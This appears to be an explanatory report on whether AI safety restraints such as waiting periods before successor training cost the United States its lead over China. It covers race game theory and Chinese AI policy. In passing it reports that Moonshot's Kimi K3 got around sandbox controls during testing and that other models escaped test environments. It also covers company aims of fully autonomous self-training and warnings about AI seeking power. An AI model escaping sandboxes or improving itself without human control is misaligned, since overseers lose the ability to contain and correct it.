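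Alexander compared this with the effect of chip exports, using estimates by the think tank IFP. Without smuggling, America would have added 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026. Smuggling at the usual rate would reduce that to ten times, and allowing direct sales of advanced chips would reduce it to about two. On the same conversion, a fall from ten times to two would shorten America's lead by eight to 17 months. Alexander noted that some of the loudest critics of safety rules, including David Sacks, supported selling more chips to China.

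The estimate of 1% to 2% doesn't apply to human sign-off on successor training. Tests and paperwork cost roughly the same however fast AI works, but a developer that waits a month loses more progress as AI speeds up research. Alexander also treated the lead as a matter of who has more chips, but a rule on successor training would affect how quickly a developer improves its methods, even if its chips stayed the same. A tenfold advantage over China also wouldn't help one American company that fell behind another.

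Alexander accepted that stronger rules might one day slow American AI substantially, perhaps at about the time China solved its chip shortage, and that the competitiveness objection would then be relevant. His comparison of scale is still useful, because even the 126 days that Gould and Bostock calculated would be at most half the loss from a fall in the compute advantage from tenfold to twofold. A government that worried mainly about the lead would protect it more by controlling chips than by avoiding a waiting period.

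### What the delays of 2026 cost

Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026. In October, Amodei, who favours restraint, acknowledged on X that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter. But a late release mainly loses a company customers and revenue. It doesn't have to slow the company's own research, because staff may still use the model internally.

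The pretraining delay that Anthropic announced in November affects research more directly. The company had already told investors, in a share prospectus filed on 26 October, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. It also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. A company has legal reasons to list every risk in a prospectus, so the warning shows that Anthropic thought such a loss possible, but not how large it would be.

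The six-week pause probably shortened the lead by less than six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and that Amodei expected it to make up some, but by no means all, of the delay. However, dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. If they stay there, capabilities research will have fewer people even after pretraining begins.

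The last of Google's four Gemini 4 models, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on 18 November. Google says it ranks first on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. The Gemini 4 releases show how quickly a rival can take advantage of any gap, but Google had almost certainly begun work on the models before Anthropic's delay, so they don't show how much the delay set Anthropic back. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. The pretraining delay won't affect customers until the next model would otherwise have been ready.

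Investors didn't seem alarmed by the announcement, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, according to The Straits Times. But the newsletter Tech Trenches pointed out that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI, which compiles stock indices, was adding Anthropic to its global ones. It also noted that nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule, so outsiders have only Anthropic's word that the delay lasted six weeks.

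OpenAI's restrictions on its Astra model in August are better documented. The company shifted chips to other models, which suggests that a developer can limit the damage from restrictions on one model, at least for a short time. Neither company's experience shows how much of its lead a developer would lose under a permanent rule, because postponing work for six weeks is far easier than reorganising research around a delay after every model.

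### What reduces the loss

Slowing the leader can also slow the companies behind it. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. They distil American models, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and train on the same specialised data more cheaply. The difference between a lag of six to seven months and one of 13 to 14 suggests that following the leader saves them about seven months. If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would go roughly six months without new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

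The effect is weaker for rules that limit chips or automated research. ChinaTalk expects such rules to shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times more computing power, so a developer that gives up a large share of its chips is set back less than people might expect. By Alexander's conversion, American developers would lose about four to seven months if they gave up half of their computing power, which is a large loss when the country's lead is six to 12 months.

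A waiting period on research does little to slow followers if the developer can still release its model. During the wait, a foreign rival could learn from the new model or use it in its own research, while the developer could not use it for research. A law could prevent this by delaying the release as well, but the developer would then lose revenue. ChinaTalk doubts that this money would necessarily go to Chinese companies.

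Better security can also protect a lead, because a rival that steals a model's trained weights gets the result of the leader's work without repeating it. Anthropic used part of its delay to move sensitive training to isolated computing clusters, and it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Suppose a theft would erase the leader's whole lead. With a six-month lead, a six-week delay would save as much time on average as it used up if it reduced the chance of theft by about 23 percentage points. With a 12-month lead, the reduction would need to be about 12 points. Those are large reductions for six weeks of work, but the security improvements would also protect later models.

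Safety rules can also protect a lead by making it harder to copy. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of SB 53, which requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased weights. Chip-location tags, which supporters of safety rules want for monitoring, would also make smuggling harder. However, some rules that require openness could help competitors. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly by arguing that the details might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Public reports from an embedded evaluator would carry the same risk.

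A rule could also save time by preventing an accident that would stop work for much longer. Alexander argued that governments overreact after disasters, and that even a small AI incident could affect the industry as the attacks of 11 September 2001 affected aviation. If an incident would halt American development for six months, a rule that shortened the lead by nine days would save as much time on average if it reduced the chance of that halt by about five percentage points. The time saved counts towards the lead only if rivals would keep working during the halt, and nobody has measured how much a waiting period would reduce the chance of an incident.

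## Why might one party's restraint make everyone less safe?

A developer that waits while its rivals carry on may lose part of its lead. That is bad for the developer, but it doesn't necessarily put anyone else in more danger. People who argue that it does endanger others usually rely on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

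In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other side does, so both race, although both would be better off if neither did. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does too, but to race if the other races. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone.

People who favour racing usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms-control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because each side would be tempted to break out of it and afraid that the other would do so first. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes him and uses a simple model to dispute his conclusion.

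If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both score 0. If one side builds it, there is some chance that it loses control of the system, which is a disaster for both. Otherwise the builder wins, and the other side loses as much as the builder gains. If both build, each has an even chance of getting there first. The tables below use 10 for winning, −10 for losing and −90 for disaster, with country A's score first in each cell. A 5% chance of disaster produces a prisoner's dilemma:

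| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| A races | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

A 20% chance of disaster, with everything else the same, produces a stag hunt:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| A races | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

In the second table, A has no reason to race if B pauses, because even a sole builder expects to score −10. The game changes when the chance of disaster passes W / (W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the size of the loss from disaster. Here that is 10 / 100, or 10%. The threshold would be 1% for someone who thought disaster was 99 times as bad as winning was good, and 50% for someone who thought the loss and the gain were the same size. Hunter Ash, a supporter of racing whom the essay also quotes, put the threshold "well north of 50%", which in this model means that losing control is less bad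 than winning is good. One commenter on the essay thought winning might be worth that much to someone who expected to shape the whole future. So people who agree about the chance of disaster can still disagree about which game they are playing.

A stag hunt doesn't guarantee restraint, because each side also needs enough confidence that the other will pause. In this model, A should pause only if it thinks the chance that B will pause is above (1 − p)W / (pD), where p is the chance of disaster. If p is 50%, A needs to be at least 11% confident that B will pause. That rises to 44% if p is 20%, and to about 90% if p is 11%.

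Both tables support the objection's point that A does better by racing if it is sure that B will race. But the chance of disaster is the same whether one country builds or both do, so A hurts itself by pausing alone without making a disaster more likely. The claim that everyone becomes less safe therefore requires an assumption missing from these tables, that the rival's AI would be more dangerous than A's.

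The tables also ignore how much speed a country gains by racing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, included it in a report for RAND, an American research organisation. Two countries each choose a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them will be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. If either country accelerates, both bear a shared cost from the added risk. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

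(0.5 − x) × (value of being first − value of being second) > shared cost

where x is the chance that a country at the normal pace beats one that accelerates. Suppose being first is worth 100 more than being second. If the slower country has a 30% chance, accelerating alone is worth 20, so the shared cost must exceed 20 before restraint becomes stable. If the slower country has a 45% chance, a cost above 5 is enough. A rule that costs a developer nine days therefore produces a very different game from one that costs it most of its lead.

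Abraham and her colleagues also considered countries that choose repeatedly, until AGI arrives, whether to accelerate or hold back. If one accelerates, the other can punish it by accelerating permanently. Restraint can last if AGI is likely to be many rounds away and both countries are better off in the meantime holding back than racing. They might not be, because they would save money but have weaker products to sell.

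*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) names five conditions that make cooperation between developers more likely, most of which correspond to cells in the tables. A developer is more likely to cooperate if it gains a lot when everyone cooperates (shared upside), loses little by cooperating alone (low exposure), gains little by cheating (low advantage) and suffers when nobody cooperates (shared downside). The fifth condition is high trust, meaning that the developer is confident the others will cooperate. A short waiting period keeps exposure low even before anyone has worked to build trust.

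### When teams trade safety for speed

The two tables fix the chance of disaster, and the RAND game gives countries only two speeds. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) lets each team choose exactly how much safety to give up. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

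A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. Armstrong and his colleagues call *e* enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also takes more risk in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance when

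*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity both mean less safety. Applying the authors' formulas with μ set to 2 gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

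Less enmity between teams always lowers the danger. Adding teams usually raises it, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts the companies towards speed.

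Information about capabilities raises the danger because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to hurry. The teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for every team to know all the capabilities than for each to know only its own.

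In all three cases the most capable team wins, and cutting corners only makes its AI more dangerous. A rule that forced every team to be fully safe would therefore remove the danger without changing who wins.

Armstrong and his colleagues didn't analyse a rule that binds only the leader, but we can calculate its effect from their assumptions. Suppose every team knows all the teams' capabilities, enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.4 ahead. Without a rule, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the highest at which the follower gains nothing by overtaking it, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If a law makes the leader fully safe, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.6, so the leader loses the race but the chance of disaster falls to about 40%.

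With a lead of 0.7, the result is the opposite. An unregulated leader would choose a safety level of 0.7, for a 30% chance of disaster. If the leader were fully safe instead, a follower would have to cut its own safety to about 0.3 to overtake it, for a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can be fully safe and still win. In this model, then, restricting only the leader makes everyone less safe when its lead is large enough to have allowed some caution but too small to allow complete caution.

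Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also found that the size of the lead matters. In their model of two states, which has not been peer-reviewed, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on expert surveys, and a state that pauses can still win if it is far enough ahead. A leader that fears catastrophe may pause while the state behind it sees a chance to overtake and races, which is the outcome the objection predicts. When the two states are nearly level, both race unless they think losing control would be very bad, in which case each pauses out of self-interest, whatever the other does.

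### When rivals can watch and respond

The teams in *Racing to the precipice* choose once and can't react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate, more slowly than a firm can develop AI at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

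If that risk is low, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is high, they can, and constant racing is no longer stable. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last, and a firm might want a joint slowdown but lose by slowing down alone. In one example, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then races again earns about 1.5% less than one that races from the start. When the risk is high, a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does.

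In the safe pattern, the leader holds its AI at the level that safety research can handle while its rival catches up, and then they advance together. That is hard for politicians to accept, and Trump and Bessent want to avoid it. If safety research is too far behind when the leader decides whether to slow down, the leader doesn't slow down at all.

In this model, a joint slowdown is easier to sustain when firms can see each other's progress. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases an AI model. A firm that cheats can then race unnoticed until its next release. If safety research moves at half of full speed, a six-month delay before release gives the cheating firm a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. When the risk is moderate, such long delays can make a joint slowdown impossible. Delays of this kind do occur. Anthropic,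 for example, had three unreleased frontier models in autumn 2026.

In Armstrong's model, teams learn how close their rivals are when they can respond only by cutting safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms instead learn whether a rival is keeping to the slower pace while there is still time to respond. So publishing a ranking of unreleased models could speed up a race with no agreement, while letting outside examiners confirm that a developer is keeping its promise could help an agreement last. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators for this. Their model has only two firms, and they think it might apply to the United States and China.

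### The self-defeating race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. People use these assumptions to justify a race between states, but Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, the race is too dangerous to be worth running.

The first danger is war. If superintelligence could make a rival's nuclear weapons useless, the rival would have a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. The state building it could avoid an attack if its rival didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, which is very difficult at that scale. Or the rival might hold back because it still hoped to win, but then the race would be so close that neither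 side could spare time for safety.

The second danger is loss of control. A decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in ability, because rivals could keep up with slow progress. A sudden jump also leaves the least time to work out how to control the system, and a system that can defeat any army would be the worst one to lose control of. The third danger would remain even if the system were controlled. Whoever controlled it would have the same advantage over their own country's courts and legislature as over foreign armies, so an American victory might not save American democracy.

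Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, but accept that a rational state might still race. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't, and that a Chinese success would be just as bad as losing control. America then builds, because 10% is the smaller risk. An agreement could reverse that choice by bringing the 20% below 10%, so it wouldn't have to be perfect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so the 20% is partly a result of America's own racing.

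This argument is strongest against people who think the lead decides everything, such as Bessent, who said nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring steady commercial and military gains, with no single decisive moment. The argument also requires both governments to see the danger. Abraham and her colleagues concluded that the United States and China would keep accelerating unless both came to believe that the risks outweigh the benefits of being first.

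Katzke and Futerman also assume that superintelligence projects are easy to spot because they need enormous data centres. They think controlling AI in general would probably fail, because its civilian and military uses look alike and it will spread through the whole economy. A waiting period on research has a similar problem, since a data centre looks the same from outside whether its researchers are using last month's model or a new one.

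### Is the rival really less careful?

Suppose a careful developer's AI would have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, a rival's AI would have a 20% chance, and each developer is equally likely to win. The overall chance of disaster is 12.5%. If the careful developer drops out, it rises to 20%. If the careful developer only waits, and its chance of winning falls from 50% to 45%, the overall chance rises to 13.25%, not counting any safety gained by waiting. But if the rival would take more care without a close competitor, cutting its risk to 10%, then dropping out would make everyone safer. The objection therefore depends on how careful the rival would be once it was ahead, which is harder to know than how careful it is now.

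In his September essay, Amodei wrote that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) replied that the danger of a Chinese lead was more asserted than demonstrated. He also noted that Amodei warns in the same essay that AI could escape human control, but when discussing China assumes that it will obey whichever government has it.

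Some developers do care less about safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But a careless project matters to the objection only if it is close enough to the frontier to take the lead, and the survey predates most of today's leading models.

Published safety policies are weak evidence of care because they are easy to write. Better evidence would come from running the same dangerous-capability tests on both sides' models, including unreleased ones, and seeing what each developer did when a test went badly. Delaying a profitable release is stronger evidence than publishing a policy. The American companies have some evidence in their favour, such as OpenAI's restrictions on Astra and Anthropic's six-week delay, but there is also evidence against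 them, including an OpenAI researcher's statement that he barely looked at raw code any more. The record of Chinese developers needs to be assessed in the same way.

Even good evidence of how a developer behaves while behind might not predict how it would behave in the lead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind that paid more. The researchers concluded that unsafe choices came partly from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not only from a taste for risk. Each player's risk affected only that player, so the experiment is weak evidence about disasters that would hurt everyone. But if governments and companies react the same way, a Chinese developer might become more careful once it was ahead, and an American one less careful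 once it was behind.

Each side can easily believe that the other is the careless one. Developers know their own precautions in detail but learn about their rivals' mostly from product launches, and racing encourages more secrecy. Officials in Beijing can also read Amodei's 2024 essay, which calls for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could push those officials to act before they think it is too late. If American companies speed up because they think China is reckless, Chinese officials have another reason to think the companies are reckless too.

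Askell and her colleagues recommended correcting such mistakes directly, including the belief that rivals' interests conflict more than they do and the habit of caring more about relative gains than absolute ones. They thought this especially important between countries with different languages and cultures. But if a rival really is reckless and close behind, better information about it would strengthen the case for staying ahead.

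## Would Chinese developers and the Chinese state accept the same limit?

In China, the government writes the rules, competing companies build the models, and some scientists have asked for more restraint than the government or the companies have shown. American politicians who say that China won't pause usually talk about these groups as a single actor. By November 2026 the Chinese government had warned several times that people could lose control of AI, but it doesn't appear to have issued any rule on AI that trains its own successor.

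### Official warnings about losing control

The warnings began with TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). TC260 is a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator of the internet and AI. The last of the framework's "ethical risks" was that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. The committee also made "innovative development" a priority and listed foreign export restrictions among the risks to the AI supply chain. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described this first version as closer to a "declaration" of goals and principles.

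A longer version followed in September 2025. The regulator now warned that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence and then acquire resources and seek power, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. It also added preventing loss of control to its principles. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called this a "major leap" in a commentary on the regulator's website. He thought the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

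An appendix to the 2025 version comes closest to a sign-off rule. It calls for human control at the "critical stages" of AI systems, so that people keep the final decision. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Sheehan and Singer (2025) also pointed to the appendix's proposals for circuit breakers and one-click controls in extreme situations. Starting to train a successor model could reasonably count as a critical stage. But the framework is not binding, so companies can legally ignore it.

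Guidance of this kind can become binding faster in China than in the United States. Within four months of the first framework, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement it, and by October 2025 some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. Ten days after the second framework was published, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks, partly by a system's level of intelligence. Regulators could later require human approval for models in the highest grade. However, Sheehan and Singer expected political content to remain the regulators' main concern and judged that Beijing still gave more weight to developing AI than to its risks.

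In May 2026, China issued more specific guidelines for AI agents. The Straits Times reported that they require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour. They also call for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. A research agent inside an AI company might fall under these guidelines, but an engineer could probably keep the final say just by clicking to approve its plan. China has not proposed embedded evaluators, although its standards let developers commission outside safety assessments. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law.

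### Xi Jinping's speech

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). He also wanted governments to keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control".

Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, knew of no earlier time Xi had mentioned loss of control over AI specifically. She cautioned that "controllability" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. It wasn't clear to her that China's leaders worry about misaligned models. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), a shorter account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes the line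 on human control but omits the one on loss of control. This is a small clue at most, since any summary omits something.

Xi also wanted AI to advance "with both speed and stability", and he urged countries to encourage open source. A Chinese waiting period would conflict with that openness, because it would also have to delay a model's publication to stop foreign rivals from using it first.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can release. Such rules would still let a developer use an unreleased model to help develop its successor. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another contributor, thought officials had treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and took it more seriously as the models neared the frontier. If so, Chinese caution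 might grow as the gap closes. Even in mid-2026, though, the government placed only modest requirements on developers of general-purpose models.

### Export controls and power over companies

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. A spokesperson said the AI controls would prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

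ChinaTalk (2026) explained that a company would need a licence to export a large model's core technology if the model took at least 10^26 computing operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten on some measure such as performance or usage. By Epoch AI's estimates, no Chinese model released as of October had used more than about a fifth of that much computing, but four had more than 2 trillion parameters.

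The draft covers only what leaves the country. A developer could hand the whole design of its next model to AI and still comply, as long as it kept the results in China. It could also keep selling foreigners access through apps and online services, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt. That exemption gives developers a reason to publish large models quickly, before the rule takes effect. ChinaTalk saw the controls on frontier models mainly as protection for intellectual property. The ministry's mention of human control is therefore weak evidence that officials want to slow research.

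The episode is better evidence of how quickly the government can act. Companies had to register exports of the listed technologies from the day of the announcement, while the ministry was still collecting comments on the draft. Chinese regulators also reviewed and reversed the sale of Manus, an agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, after the American company Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. A government with these powers could probably order domestic developers to keep a person in charge of successor training, and could do so sooner than the US Congress could pass a law. The main uncertainty is whether China's leaders would want to.

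### What Chinese companies have automated

Chinese developers advertise their progress towards self-improving AI. The Chinese technology publication Leiphone claimed in a survey of the field, *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统* (October 2026), that a start-up could raise its valuation by at least a fifth just by putting "self-training" in its business plan.

MiniMax described its M2.7 model as the company's first to take a deep part in "its own evolution". According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*, the model handled 30% to 50% of a research team's workflow, including literature searches, debugging and the analysis of results, while people stepped in for critical decisions. In one experiment it spent more than 100 rounds improving a model's coding performance without help. It studied failures, changed the code, tested the result and decided whether to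 keep the change. MiniMax reported a 30% gain on its internal tests. The company says it aims to move gradually to "full autonomy", with no human involvement in preparing data, training or evaluation.

In September 2026, Tang Jie, chief scientist of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), said an agent had taken two weeks to build, from scratch, the software that serves one of the company's models to users, working on a cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips. The company said the system handled 3.2 times as much work as the first version and cost about as much per unit of text as one running on mainstream Nvidia chips. Z.ai's shares rose 8.29% that day. Tang had already announced that GLM-6.0, a future model, would be "fully self-training", and the company planned to spend about 60% of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising on self-improvement.

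Other companies have automated different parts of the work. ModelBest reported that AI wrote a complete program for training large models, which matched the baseline speed of Nvidia's established software in eight hours and overtook it within two and a half days. The company estimated that the same job would take three to five top engineers at least six months. DeepSeek and Tsinghua University built a system that creates about 3 million sandboxes (sealed-off environments where agents can practise) a day. At Moonshot, an agent monitors training runs and, when something goes wrong, picks one of 26 stored recovery plans and restores an earlier state.

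People still make the larger decisions at all these companies. Leiphone concluded that no Chinese company yet dared to let AI rewrite the weights of its main model, and that ModelBest's AI did not decide what to train or why. It also described a five-level scale of self-improvement that 35 researchers from Chinese universities and companies published in September. They placed most of the leading systems worldwide between the first and second levels, and found complete self-improvement only in a few restricted laboratory prototypes. A ban on training successors without human involvement would therefore have stopped little of what Chinese companies did in 2026, but it would conflict with MiniMax's stated aim, and perhaps with GLM-6.0. Tang said the hardest problem was getting a model to judge reliably when to stop, when to correct itself and how to assess its own training.

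Several of these companies have also made safety promises. Z.ai, under its old name, was among the 16 companies that signed voluntary commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to define the risks they would not tolerate, and to hold back a model if they couldn't keep it within those limits. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of voluntary commitments in December 2024, which covers matters such as testing models by attacking them. Neither document requires a company to wait or get approval before it lets AI work on a successor model.

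How companies behave after a worrying test result would be more informative than their promises. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 model got around the controls of a sandbox during testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. Moonshot had published the model's weights in July, so nobody could recall the model. American models have escaped test environments too, but their developers usually keep the weights private and can restrict a model afterwards, as OpenAI did with Astra.

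### Do fewer chips make automation more attractive?

Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones, and it isn't obvious whether this makes them more or less eager to automate research. Suppose a project takes 75 hours of people's work in either country, plus 25 hours of computing at an American laboratory. A Chinese laboratory with a third as many chips needs 75 hours of computing. If AI does the people's share 50 times faster, it takes 1.5 hours. The figures are illustrative, but they show how the shortage matters:

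| Which laboratory uses AI for research | American laboratory | Chinese laboratory | Faster laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 hours | 150 hours | American, 1.5 times |
| Both | 26.5 hours | 76.5 hours | American, 2.9 times |
| Only the American | 26.5 hours | 150 hours | American, 5.7 times |
| Only the Chinese | 100 hours | 76.5 hours | Chinese, 1.3 times |

Automation helps the Chinese laboratory less because that laboratory spends more of its time waiting for chips. The American advantage therefore grows when both automate, and a limit that both obeyed would shrink it. On these numbers, a Chinese government that cared only about its position relative to America should prefer a shared limit to an unrestricted race. But it would do best if only America gave up automation, which is the outcome the competitiveness objection predicts.

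The last row depends heavily on the size of the chip gap. If the gap between the two laboratories were tenfold, as Alexander estimated for the two countries, the Chinese laboratory would need 250 hours of computing and would be slower in every row. A waiting period would also slow the American laboratory far less than the table implies, since its researchers would still have their older models.

Scarce chips create a strong incentive to automate the writing of software that gets more out of each chip. ModelBest reported that its AI-written code for Huawei's chips ran 1.6 to 5 times as fast as the runner-up's in standard tests. If similar software made all the Chinese laboratory's computing 1.6 times as fast, its project would take about 48 hours instead of 76.5. This incentive may explain why so much of Chinese companies' published work concerns serving systems, training software and chip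 code.

A shortage of researchers adds to Chinese developers' incentive to automate AI research. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. Agents could stand in for researchers these companies can't recruit. But agents also need chips, so a company short of both researchers and chips has to choose between running more agents and more experiments.

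### Scientists and the 2024 red line

The 2024 statement that no AI should improve itself without human approval and assistance came out of a meeting in Beijing, and many of its signatories were Chinese. They included the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Xue Lan, who has chaired the government's expert committee on AI governance. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the company that is now Z.ai, also signed. The statement covers the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability, so it applies to training a successor as well as to a model that alters itself. Z.ai has not said how much of the work on a "fully self-training" GLM-6.0 people would approve and help with, so it is unclear whether that training would meet the statement's condition.

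The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tried to turn the concern into tests. Its July 2025 risk assessments covered seven areas, including uncontrolled autonomous AI research. In each area, the laboratory sets a yellow line for early warning and a red line for risk it considers intolerable. None of the models it tested had reached the yellow line for autonomous research, but those models are now more than a year old. Companies are not required to use the laboratory's method.

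Chinese scientists are also building the systems that such a limit would govern. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University developed ASI-Evolve, which proposes changes to a model's data, design or learning method, runs the experiments and uses the results to choose what to try next. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* reported that ASI-Evolve improved one component by 0.97 points on a standard test, compared with 0.34 points for a human design. Xu Weixian, one of the researchers, said people always proposed each experiment's purpose and core ideas. If so, the work would meet a loose version of the red line, in which people set the direction, but not necessarily a strict one, in which they must understand each improvement.

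These scientists may influence the state, but their signatures don't commit it. Wang's commentary on the 2025 framework shows that researchers can explain official policy on the regulator's website. But none of the official measures up to November 2026 adopted the Beijing red line.

### "Containment"

Amodei's September essay proposed a slowdown together with tighter restrictions on China. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, the essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Amodei wanted to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" so that they would be able to slow down.

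Beijing responded to the essay within two days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times went further, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, attributed the phrase to Xi, but the Associated Press traced it to the newspaper's editorial. An editorial in Global Times commits the government to much less than a remark by Xi would.

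If America wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to chips, asked Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" A Chinese official who fully believed Amodei's warnings could still reject his package, because it would both slow China down and leave it further behind. The rejection therefore doesn't show how Beijing would respond to a limit without chip controls.

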